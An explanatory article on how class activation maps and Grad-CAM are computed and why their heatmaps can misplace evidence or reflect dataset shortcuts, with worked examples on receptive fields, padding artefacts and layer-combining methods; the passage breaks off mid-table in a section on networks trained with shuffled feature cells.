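# Failure modes of class activation maps: lost location in deep layers and reliance on dataset statistics

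## How a class activation map is made and what it is taken to show

A class activation map is used to show which regions of an image led a neural network to its classification. It is a weighted sum of the grids of numbers that one layer of the network produces for the image, with weights that depend on the class. Software enlarges this sum to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap, usually with red for high values and blue for low ones. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to a much wider range of networks and is now the dominant version in medical imaging.

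People use heatmaps to check whether a classifier is right for good reasons, but this check can fail in two ways. The numbers in a late layer may not describe the part of the image beneath them, so the map highlights the wrong place. Or the map may correctly highlight what the classifier relies on, but this is something other than the object, such as the water around a duck, because ducks and water appeared together in the training images. Both faults can produce the same heatmap, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the map is made.

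### From pixels to a class score

The original method applies to convolutional neural networks, which receive a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters over the grid. Each filter is a small block of numbers, often three cells high and three wide. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the values beneath them and adds the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern and small or negative elsewhere. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The result for each filter is a new grid, called a feature map, with high numbers where the pattern occurs.

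Each filter, or channel, produces one feature map, so a layer with 1,024 filters produces 1,024 feature maps of the same height and width. Each position in their shared grid is called a cell and holds one number per channel.

Each convolutional layer after the first runs its filters over the feature maps of the layer before it, and the patterns grow more complex with depth, from edges and textures to something like a wheel or a beak. Pooling steps between some layers shrink the grid by replacing each small block of cells with its largest value or its mean, so the last convolutional layer has a coarse grid. In VGG-16, a 2014 network that appears throughout this literature, this grid measures 14 by 14 for an image 224 pixels wide. Each cell then corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, although the region that can influence the cell, its receptive field, is far larger.

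The remaining layers turn the feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Training adjusts the filters and weights until the correct class tends to score highest. In ordinary image classification the training labels give only the class of the image. Nobody tells the network where the object is, so whatever a class activation map reveals about location is a by-product.

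### The original map

Many networks of the early 2010s ended in fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell of the grid. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers. In their place they put global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the mean of its cells, followed by a single weighted sum for each class. Let $A_k(x,y)$ be the value of channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, let $Z$ be the number of cells, let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and let $b_c$ be a constant, the bias. The class score is then

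$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) \right).$$

Both sums are finite, so their order makes no difference. Adding over channels first gives

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y) \right).$$

The expression in the last pair of brackets has one value for each cell. It is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y).$$

The mean of the map equals the class score minus the bias, so the map shows exactly how much each cell at the last convolutional layer adds to the score. Zhou and colleagues summed the cells instead of averaging them, so the sum of their map equals the score. They also set the bias to zero, having found that it made almost no difference to accuracy.

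A network with two channels and a grid of two by two cells is enough to see this at work. Suppose that for some photograph the feature maps are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the class "duck" has weight 1 for channel 1, weight 0.5 for channel 2 and no bias. The channel means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$. The map is

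$$M_{\text{duck}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its mean is $5/4 = 1.25$ again. Four fifths of the score comes from the top left cell and one fifth from the bottom right.

Softmax compares the scores of all classes, so one class's score does not determine the classification by itself. If we add a class "goose" with weights 1 and 0, its score is 1 and the only bright cell in its map is the top left. The duck score is 0.25 higher, and all of that difference comes from the bottom right cell, the fainter of the two bright cells in the duck map. The brightest cell in a heatmap can therefore contribute nothing to the choice between the two most likely classes. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, describes a variant named Finer-CAM that addresses this by mapping the difference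 between the scores of two similar classes.

The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image. Software usually also rescales the values so that the highest one gets the hottest colour, which means a map with a peak of 4 can look identical to one with a peak of 0.04. The colours show how a score is divided among the cells, but not how large it is.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the bright regions matched real objects. They fine-tuned their modified networks on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, covering 1,000 classes. To turn a map into a box, they kept the cells above 20% of the maximum and drew a rectangle around the largest connected region. They then compared this rectangle with a box drawn by a human annotator. With five guesses per image, their version of GoogLeNet failed to name and box the object correctly in 43.0% of validation images. Extra rules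 for choosing the boxes lowered the error to 37.1% on the test set, a strong result in 2015 for a network trained without boxes. On the same test set, AlexNet, an older network trained with human-drawn boxes, had an error of 34.2%, and GoogLeNet trained with such boxes had an error of 26.7%.

Their results also include an early sign that depth can harm localisation. The unmodified GoogLeNet ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Zhou and colleagues removed its final layers to get a 14 by 14 grid and added one new convolutional layer. Top-5 classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%, but localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attributed the better localisation to the finer grid.

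### Grad-CAM

The original method works only when global average pooling and a single weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer. Any other network must be rebuilt and retrained, which lowers its accuracy somewhat. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that the top-1 error of VGG-16 rose from 30.4% to 33.4% after the conversion.

Grad-CAM avoids the conversion by taking its channel weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. Networks compute gradients during training anyway, so the calculation is cheap. Grad-CAM averages them over all the cells of a channel and uses the average as the channel's weight:

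$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(x,y) \right).$$

On a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM reproduces the original map up to a constant factor. In the duck example, raising any cell of channel 1 by one unit raises both the channel's mean and the score by 0.25, so $\alpha_1 = 0.25$. The same calculation gives $\alpha_2 = 0.125$. The Grad-CAM map has 1 in the top left and 0.25 in the bottom right, a quarter of the earlier values, so the two heatmaps are the same after rescaling.

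In networks where further layers with their own ReLUs follow the feature maps, the score is no longer a weighted sum of the cells, so the map cannot account for it exactly. The gradient gives only the score's slope at the current image, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues describe their weight as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. Averaging a channel's gradient over the cells introduces a further error when the gradient differs from cell to cell.

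The final ReLU also removes evidence against a class. Suppose a class "heron" has weights −0.5 and 1 in the same small network. Its original map has −2 in the top left and 2 in the bottom right, and its score is zero. Grad-CAM sets the negative cell to zero, which leaves one bright cell for a class with no net support. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only the features that count in favour of a class, and they expected negative values to belong to other objects in the picture. In their test on ImageNet boxes, with one guess per image, the localisation error was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. This is a large gain in agreement with human-drawn boxes, but it doesn't establish whether the clipped map gives a better account of the network.

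Grad-CAM also requires the user to choose a layer, which the original method did not. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between semantics and spatial detail. They cited earlier research which found that deeper layers capture higher-level content such as object parts, and noted that convolutional layers "naturally retain spatial information", which fully connected layers lose.

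This was an expectation about networks in general, with little direct evidence behind it. In an appendix they drew Grad-CAM maps for the class "tiger cat" at several depths of AlexNet and VGG-16, and judged by eye that the maps got worse towards the shallower layers. The comparison supports using the last layer over earlier ones, but does not test whether features in the last layer keep their original locations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still lists careful selection of the layer among the requirements of Grad-CAM, and warns that the maps may highlight background or imaging artefacts. Some later methods combine layers. LayerCAM, which Eshghi and colleagues count among the most influential, weights each cell by its own positive gradient and merges fine detail from shallow layers with class evidence from deep ones.

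### Two assumptions behind a heatmap

Heatmaps affect how far people trust a network. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of explanations, one from VGG-16 and one from the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both networks had classified correctly. The explanations combined Grad-CAM with a finer pixel-level method. From these pictures alone, the workers correctly rated VGG-16 as more reliable, with an average score of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. However, judging a network by its heatmaps depends on two assumptions that viewers rarely make consciously.

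One assumption is that a bright cell marks evidence at that place in the image. Zhou and colleagues said they expected this from earlier work. They reasoned that each channel responds to some visual pattern within its receptive field, so its feature map records where that pattern is present, and simply enlarging the class activation map identifies the relevant regions. The derivation of the map does not prove this assumption, because it divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer but does not show which pixels gave each cell its value.

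The other assumption is that the evidence is the labelled object, so a viewer who sees red over a duck concludes that the network recognised the duck. But a class score can rise for anything that helped to predict the label during training. Zhou and colleagues' examples include actions, for which no single object carries the label. Their map for "brushing teeth" is bright on the toothbrush, and the one for "cutting trees" is bright on the chainsaw. It is reasonable for a network to use a toothbrush as evidence of brushing teeth, but the same kind of reliance is a fault when the network uses water as evidence of a duck.

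The assumption about place concerns the map, and the assumption about the object concerns the network. Either can fail while the other holds. Take a photograph of a duck on a pond, and suppose for simplicity that a misplaced map swaps the two regions:

| | Map in the right place | Map misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the duck | Bright on the duck | Bright on the water |
| Classifier relies on the water | Bright on the water | Bright on the duck |

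A heatmap that is bright on the water can come from a bad classifier with an accurate map or a good classifier with a misplaced one. A heatmap that looks right is just as ambiguous, since it can come from a good classifier with an accurate map or a bad classifier with a misplaced one. It is probably also more dangerous, because people are less likely to investigate it.

Researchers measure two properties of a heatmap, faithfulness and localisation. Faithfulness is the degree to which the heatmap marks the evidence that the network's output depends on. Localisation is the degree to which it overlaps the labelled object or a region that an annotator has marked. Localisation can be measured from the heatmap and the annotation alone, as in the ImageNet box test, but measuring faithfulness requires changing part of the image, running the network again and recording how the class score changes.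 Eshghi and colleagues warn against conflating the two, because a map can overlap the object when the model relied on the background, and a faithful map can reveal an unwanted shortcut. In the pond example, a map that highlights the duck can score well on localisation whether or not the network relied on the duck, which is what a faithfulness test checks.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured both properties. To measure faithfulness, they covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in the heatmap. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical order, and 0 would mean no relation. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects, Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and the original method 0.208. They correctly concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its rivals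 by this measure, but 0.254 is still weak agreement. Covering a patch is an imperfect reference because it also creates an image unlike any in the training set, but the result gives little support for reading a heatmap as a list of what the network needed.

A decade of further work has improved on those scores without closing the gap. Eshghi and colleagues report that several newer ways of weighting the channels are more faithful, but that a newer method is not necessarily better on every test. Many of the numbers in different papers cannot be compared because the papers use different layers, thresholds and ways of altering the image. Eshghi and colleagues judge that no single weighting rule yet works with any model, takes little computation, and guarantees a sharp map that shows what caused the output.

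### Where people use the maps

Much of the current use is in medicine. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies from 2022 to 2026 on tasks such as finding tooth decay in X-rays. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. It is also the usual baseline for brain scans, and *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* counts it in 9 of the 19 studies from 2026 in its survey. Outside medicine, *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases from photographs, treats Grad-CAM as a check on whether a model relies on the diseased patch of a leaf or on soil and lighting. Reliance on soil and lighting doesn't show in the overall accuracy until the model is tested on images from another collection. Other researchers train a network on image labels alone, then use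 the bright regions of its maps as rough outlines from which a second network learns to trace objects.

Few studies check their explanations quantitatively. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covered 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of the 193 that validated their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users and 10 on quantitative measures. For three-dimensional scans, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found quantitative measures of the explanation in 4 of 32 studies. The dental review by Al-Hammad and colleagues separates localisation from faithfulness most clearly. It found that 56 of its 61 studies checked, mostly by eye, whether the highlighted region was in the right place or made anatomical sense. Six used formal measures of localisation, and none tested faithfulness.

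## Why a point on the heatmap is hard to trace to a patch of the image

Interpreting a heatmap in terms of pixels assumes that each cell describes the patch of image beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this "a huge leap of trust". It then defends the assumption by arguing that convolutional networks keep information local, since a cell responds only to pixels inside its receptive field. How well this defence holds depends on how large the field is and which pixels in it have the most influence.

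### How large the receptive field is

The size of a receptive field follows from the architecture. Two numbers describe each convolutional or pooling layer. The kernel size $k$ is the width of its filter in cells, and the stride $s$ is how many cells the filter moves at a time. A stride of 2 halves the width of the grid, so neighbouring cells end up twice as far apart when measured in image pixels. Call this distance the step, $j$. A filter that is $k$ cells wide adds $k-1$ steps to the field:

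$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = s_l\, j_{l-1},$$

starting from $r_0 = j_0 = 1$ for a single pixel. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve an equivalent recursion and get

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i .$$

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. Each layer uses a 3×3 kernel and a stride of 1, so it widens the receptive field by two steps, where a step is the distance in image pixels between neighboring positions in the layer's input. The pooling layers between blocks use a 2×2 kernel and a stride of 2, so each widens the field by one step and then doubles the step size.

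| Block | Convolutional layers | Step in pixels | Field after the last convolution | Field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 196 | 212 |

At the last convolutional layer, each cell has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, and neighboring cells are 16 pixels apart. The region that can influence a cell therefore has 150 times the area of the square that the cell fills on the heatmap. For a cell near the middle of a 224×224-pixel image, that region covers 77% of the image.

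ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, goes further. It begins with a convolution of kernel 7 and stride 2 and a pooling layer of kernel 3 and stride 2, which together give a field of 11 pixels and a step of 4. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block contains one layer with a kernel of 3, and its other layers have a kernel of 1, which adds nothing. At steps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, the field grows to

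$$11 + 3 \times 8 + 4 \times 16 + 6 \times 32 + 3 \times 64 = 483 \text{ pixels}.$$

In this network, the receptive field of each cell in the final 7 by 7 grid is more than twice as wide as the image. It reaches 241 pixels to each side of its centre, so even a cell in the top left corner can respond to a pixel in the bottom right. Because all 49 cells have the whole image in their receptive fields, a cell's receptive field does not rule out any part of the image as a source of its activation.

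Araujo, Norris and Sim list networks with even larger receptive fields, up to 3,039 pixels for Inception-ResNet-v2, a 2016 network. They also found that accuracy on ImageNet rises with receptive field size, with diminishing returns, although the networks they compared differ in many other ways.

### Why the centre of the field matters most

These figures count every pixel that can influence the cell, however slightly. The influence is very uneven, because a pixel near the centre of the field has many more routes to the cell than one at the edge. With three layers of 3×3 kernels, all weights equal to 1 and no ReLUs, the seven pixels along one axis of the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the cell. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and each corner pixel has one.

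Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens as layers accumulate. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel, and called the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a stack of $n$ layers with equal weights, the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

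$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}} .$$

The full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$, but the bell curve widens only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the full one. With 20 layers and kernels of width 3, the full field is 41 pixels wide and the curve's standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, so most of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels. In experiments, networks with random weights behaved much the same way, and adding ReLUs made the curve only slightly less regular.

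Trained networks also have effective fields well below the theoretical size. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label each pixel of street scenes. Cells in its top convolutional layer had a theoretical field 505 pixels across, but the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. They concluded that a lot of local information survives many layers of convolution. Heatmaps often look right probably mainly because the pixels beneath a cell usually influence it more than distant ones do.

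The result still leaves plenty of room for error. An effective field of 150 pixels would cover about a third of a 224-pixel image, enough to include both a duck and the water beside it. If the influence followed an exact bell curve in two dimensions, about 14% of it would also come from more than two standard deviations from the center.

Also, most of the findings are averages over many inputs. ReLUs switch routes on and off depending on the image, so the influence on a cell in one photograph can differ considerably from the average. Training also changes the effective field. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), which describes a network that estimates radar images from satellite data, points out that nobody can therefore calculate the effective field from the architecture alone. It has to be measured on the trained network.

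Unequal weights can also move the peak of the bell curve away from the middle of the field. The formula above assumes equal weights, but Luo and colleagues treat both cases. If every layer gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the left, middle and right cells, each layer moves the peak 0.3 cells to the left. After 20 layers with a step of one pixel, the peak is 6 pixels off centre and the standard deviation is only 3.5 pixels. Real filters differ from one another and their shifts partly cancel, but they need not cancel completely.

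### What enlargement adds and hides

The final grid of ResNet-50 has 49 cells and the image has 50,176 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which makes each pixel a weighted mean of the nearest cells. If one cell has the value 4 and its neighbour 0, the heatmap falls smoothly from 4 to 0 over the 32 pixels between their centres. The network computed none of the values in between, so the gradual fading from red to blue comes entirely from the interpolation and makes the heatmap look more detailed than the network's output.

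Interpolation also can't create a new peak, so the hottest spot on the map must be at one of the 49 cell centres. If two small objects fall within the same cell, the map can't separate them. Thin objects may disappear. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for outlining objects. They reported a failure on an image of bicycles and thought the 14 by 14 grid might be the cause.

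The heatmap can also be slightly misaligned with the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim derive a formula for the centre of each cell's receptive field. The centre depends on the padding that each layer adds at the border. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the formula puts the first centre at pixel 7.5, the middle of the first 16-pixel square. For ResNet-50, their values put it at pixel 2, but ordinary enlargement draws the first cell around pixel 15.5. The whole heatmap is therefore about 13 pixels too far right and down. This shift hardly matters for a large dog in the middle of a photograph, but it could matter for a small lesion in a scan.

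### Activations that come from the border

A filter three cells wide needs a neighbour on each side of a cell, but cells at the border of the grid are missing a neighbour. Most networks therefore pad the grid with a ring of zeros. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this padding creates artifacts in the feature maps that match nothing in the image.

Researchers investigated a traffic light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. To isolate the cause, they gave the network an input of all zeros. As expected, the first layer's average feature map was constant. In the second layer, a border one cell wide differed from the rest, because the first layer's constant terms had made its output non-zero and the ring of zeros padded around that output now formed an edge. The border grew thicker with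 each layer, and by the eighth layer the lines were spreading inwards. A real traffic light in the affected band got a detection score of 7%, but the score became high again when they shifted the image up or down. After they replaced the zero padding with mirrored values from the edge of the grid, the model detected lights in the former blind spots.

The work of Alsallakh and colleagues also applies to ordinary image classifiers. When a ResNet receives a 224-pixel input, its stride-2 layers use the padding only at the top and left. Several trained networks had lopsided average filters near these layers, and such asymmetry can move the centre of a cell's influence. When they retrained the networks on 225-pixel images, which makes the padding equal on all sides, the filters became much more symmetrical and the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG networks avoid the problem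 because their pooling layers use no padding.

A class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so it can inherit their artefacts, although Alsallakh and colleagues did not test class activation maps. The artefacts in different channels may cancel or add up, so their visibility depends on the channel weights. One check is to make a map for a blank image, because any structure in that map must come from the network.

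The network can also rely on activity at the border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) identified filters that specialise in detecting the padding, and estimated that they make up at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks. These filters alter the scores of most classes, and mostly lower those of fine-grained classes such as animal species. A bright strip along the edge of a heatmap could therefore accurately show what the network relies on, yet be unrelated to the content of the photograph. Where the border lowers a class's score, Grad-CAM's final ReLU can hide the effect.

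### Choosing a layer

Receptive fields are much smaller in shallow layers. A cell at the end of VGG-16's second block responds to a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so there is little doubt about where its information comes from. But a patch that small rarely identifies an object. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps got worse as they moved to shallower layers, and they attributed this to the cells there responding only to local features that the next layers use. In a photo of a duck, an edge detector responds to the duck, the reeds and the ripples, and Grad-CAM gives all of that detector's cells the same weight.

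*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) measures the effect of depth with two perturbation tests on 2,000 ImageNet images. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image, starting with the hottest in the heatmap, and records how quickly the probability of the class rises. The deletion test blurs pixels in the same order and records how quickly the probability falls. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives one score, where higher is better. The table compares maps from one layer with maps that combine all layers from the last down to the one named. Both kinds of map use the same rule for weighting channels.

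| Layer at the end of | VGG-16, one layer | VGG-16, combined | ResNet-50, one layer | ResNet-50, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block or stage 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Block or stage 4 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Block or stage 3 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Block or stage 2 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Block or stage 1 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Maps from a single shallow layer do badly in both networks, which agrees with what Selvaraju and colleagues saw by eye. But the last layer is not always the best. In ResNet-50, a map from the fourth stage alone scored 0.39, as high as the combination of all five. That stage has a grid of 14 by 14 cells and a receptive field of 291 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 cells and 483 pixels in the last stage. Anyone who uses Grad-CAM on a ResNet could try this layer with almost no extra effort.

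### Three ways to combine layers

LayerCAM, published in 2021, deals with the edge detector problem through its separate weight for each cell:

$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)} \right) A_k(x,y) \right).$$

LayerCAM can give an edge on the duck more weight than an edge in the reeds. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes LayerCAM with merged maps from several depths as particularly effective for small or subtle features, and cites earlier studies in which LayerCAM located objects better than Grad-CAM. But in the last layer of a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every cell of a channel. LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM there only by dropping channels with negative weights, so any finer detail must come from the shallower layers.

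Englebert and colleagues found that LayerCAM's maps pick up noise from the gradients, and designed Poly-CAM to work without gradients. Poly-CAM weights each channel by hiding or revealing the parts of the image where that channel is active and measuring how much the class probability changes. It starts with the last layer's map and works backwards. At each step, it enlarges the current map to the grid of the next shallower layer, divides each value in that layer's map by the mean of its block, and multiplies the two maps together.

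Suppose a coarse cell has the value 4 and the four finer cells beneath it have the values 6, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing the finer values by their mean, 2, gives 3, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying these by 4 gives 12, 4, 0 and 0, and their mean is 4, the same as the coarse cell's value. Apart from some smoothing when the map is enlarged, the deep layer determines the total for each block, and the shallow layer determines only how that total is distributed within the block.

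RefineCAM, which Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* in May 2026, is simpler and works with any rule for weighting channels. It makes one map for each chosen layer, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \geq l} L^c_{l'},$$

where $l$ is the shallowest layer used and the product includes the chosen layers at that depth or deeper. It then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 in four maps ends up at 0.58 before rescaling. One with 0.9 in three maps and 0.1 in the fourth ends up at 0.07. Every layer can veto a pixel, which removes much of the clutter that shallow maps show.

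Domeniconi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with five existing methods and four networks. They used a composite score that is higher for maps that pass a perturbation test, are stable and are compact. The score rose in 13 of the 20 combinations. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, it rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. With LayerCAM, it rose by only 0.03 and 0.06 on the same two networks. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, the score fell for four of the five methods, and with Guided Grad-CAM it fell on every network.

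The baseline for these gains is the same method applied to the shallowest layer, where class activation maps are known to be poor. The experiment does not compare RefineCAM with the last-layer map that most people use. Compactness is also one of the three parts of the score, so a map can score higher just by covering less of the image.

### Whether sharper maps place the evidence better

A sharp map can be much more useful if the evidence is in the right place. Englebert and colleagues show an X-ray of a broken bone where the original class activation map is a large blob extending well beyond the fracture. The Poly-CAM map highlights the bone fragment and the irregular edges marked by an annotator. A doctor would get more from the second map, although this is a single example and agreement with an annotator measures localisation.

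Both Poly-CAM and RefineCAM take their broad layout from the deep layers. If the last layer places the evidence for a duck in the water region, Poly-CAM keeps it there and traces the ripples in fine detail. RefineCAM can't move it to the duck, because the duck is dark in the deep map and stays dark after multiplication. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover regions the original maps omit. The crisp outline comes from edges that the shallow layers detect, so it would be just as crisp around the wrong object.

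The fine detail also depends on how the map is computed. When Englebert and colleagues left out the division by the block mean, the maps for the same network shrank to high-contrast features such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes also marked things outside the object. Their test scores suggest that the extra detail makes the maps only slightly more faithful. On VGG-16, combining all five layers gave a map with 256 times as many cells as the last layer alone, but raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.46. They regard visual inspection as the best way to compare methods, but it would miss a map that has sharp edges and is in the wrong place.

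LayerCAM seems more likely to correct a misplaced map, at least when it uses only shallow layers. The gradient at a shallow cell accounts for every path from that cell through the deeper grids to the class score. If information about the duck drifts to a deeper cell over the water, the gradient can still be traced back to the duck. But a gradient measures only the response to a small change, and gradients in shallow layers are noisy. In tests by Englebert and colleagues, LayerCAM's standard combination of layers scored 0.44 on VGG-16, compared with 0.40 for Grad-CAM, and both scored 0.35 on ResNet-50.

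## Why training does not force the last layers to keep features in place

A sharper map doesn't help if the last layer's evidence for a duck is in the cells over the water. Standard classifier training does not prevent this, because the class scores depend only on the average of each of the last feature maps. Most networks still keep much of the original layout because of how convolutions work, not because training enforces it.

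### What the pooled score ignores

The mean of a feature map does not depend on the order of its cells. In the duck example, channel 1 had a 4 in the top left cell and channel 2 had a 2 in the bottom right. Suppose the two values trade places:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The channel means are still 1 and 0.5, so the duck score is still 1.25. The map, however, becomes

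$$M_{\text{duck}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with its peak in the opposite corner. The goose score also stays at 1, so the probabilities are the same as before and nothing in the output reveals the change.

Each channel can be rearranged independently. If only the 4 moves, both values end up in the bottom right cell, which then holds 5 while the other three hold 0, and the score is still 1.25. In a 7 by 7 grid, a channel with 49 different values has 49!, or about $6 \times 10^{62}$, arrangements with the same mean.

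The gradients that drive training are just as indifferent to location. Training reduces a loss, usually $L = -\log P_t$, where $t$ is the correct class. With global average pooling and a single weighted sum, the derivative of the loss with respect to one cell is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k(x,y)} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_c (P_c - y_c)\, w_k^c,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The right-hand side does not contain $x$ or $y$. If duck and goose are the only classes, the duck has a probability of 0.56, and the derivative for channel 2 is $\frac{1}{4} \times (0.56 - 1) \times 0.5 = -0.055$ at all four cells. A small increase in channel 2 lowers the loss equally whether it occurs over the duck or over the water.

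Networks that end in fully connected layers have a separate weight for every cell, so their scores depend on the order of the cells. But if a network rearranged the cells in the same way for every image, rearranging the weights to match would restore the original outputs, so training doesn't tie the cells to particular places in these networks either.

The loss permits rearranging the cells, but a real network cannot do so freely because a convolution applies the same filter at every position. For example, the network cannot swap two distant cells and leave the others unchanged.

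### Moving a feature map with an ordinary convolution

A convolution can, however, shift a whole feature map. Take a 3×3 filter whose only non-zero weight is a 1 immediately to the left of the centre:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B(x,y) = A(x-1,\,y).$$

Each output cell copies the input cell to its left, so the pattern moves one cell to the right. A row with the values 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, and its mean stays at 0.8. A ReLU after the layer changes nothing because none of the values are negative.

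The score changes only when the shift pushes nonzero values off the edge. Shifting the row 0, 0, 0, 3, 1 one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 3. The 1 drops off the right side, a zero from the padding enters on the left, and the mean falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The shift would not affect the score for an object in the middle of the photograph.

A layer can shift all its channels by one cell if each filter takes input only from its own channel. In the last grid of ResNet-50, where a cell is 32 pixels wide, three such layers would move the heatmap by 96 pixels, more than 40% of the width of the image. This is harder in a real ResNet because each block adds its input to its output, so the block would also have to subtract the unshifted copy.

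The loss neither favours nor prevents such a shift. Filters start with random weights that have no preferred direction, so a large uniform shift is unlikely to arise by chance. It can be produced deliberately, as in 2019, when Heo and colleagues fine-tuned networks so that their heatmaps moved while their accuracy barely changed.

### Networks trained with shuffled cells

*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2020) tested how much classifiers need spatial layout by destroying it. Before a convolution, the procedure randomly shuffles the cells of each feature map. It shuffles each channel in a different order, so values that came from the same place no longer share a cell. The orders change with each pass through the network, during testing as well as training, so the network can't learn to reverse them.

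They applied this to the last 30% of VGG-16's convolutional layers, using CIFAR-100, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in 100 classes.

| Training | Testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 74.10% |
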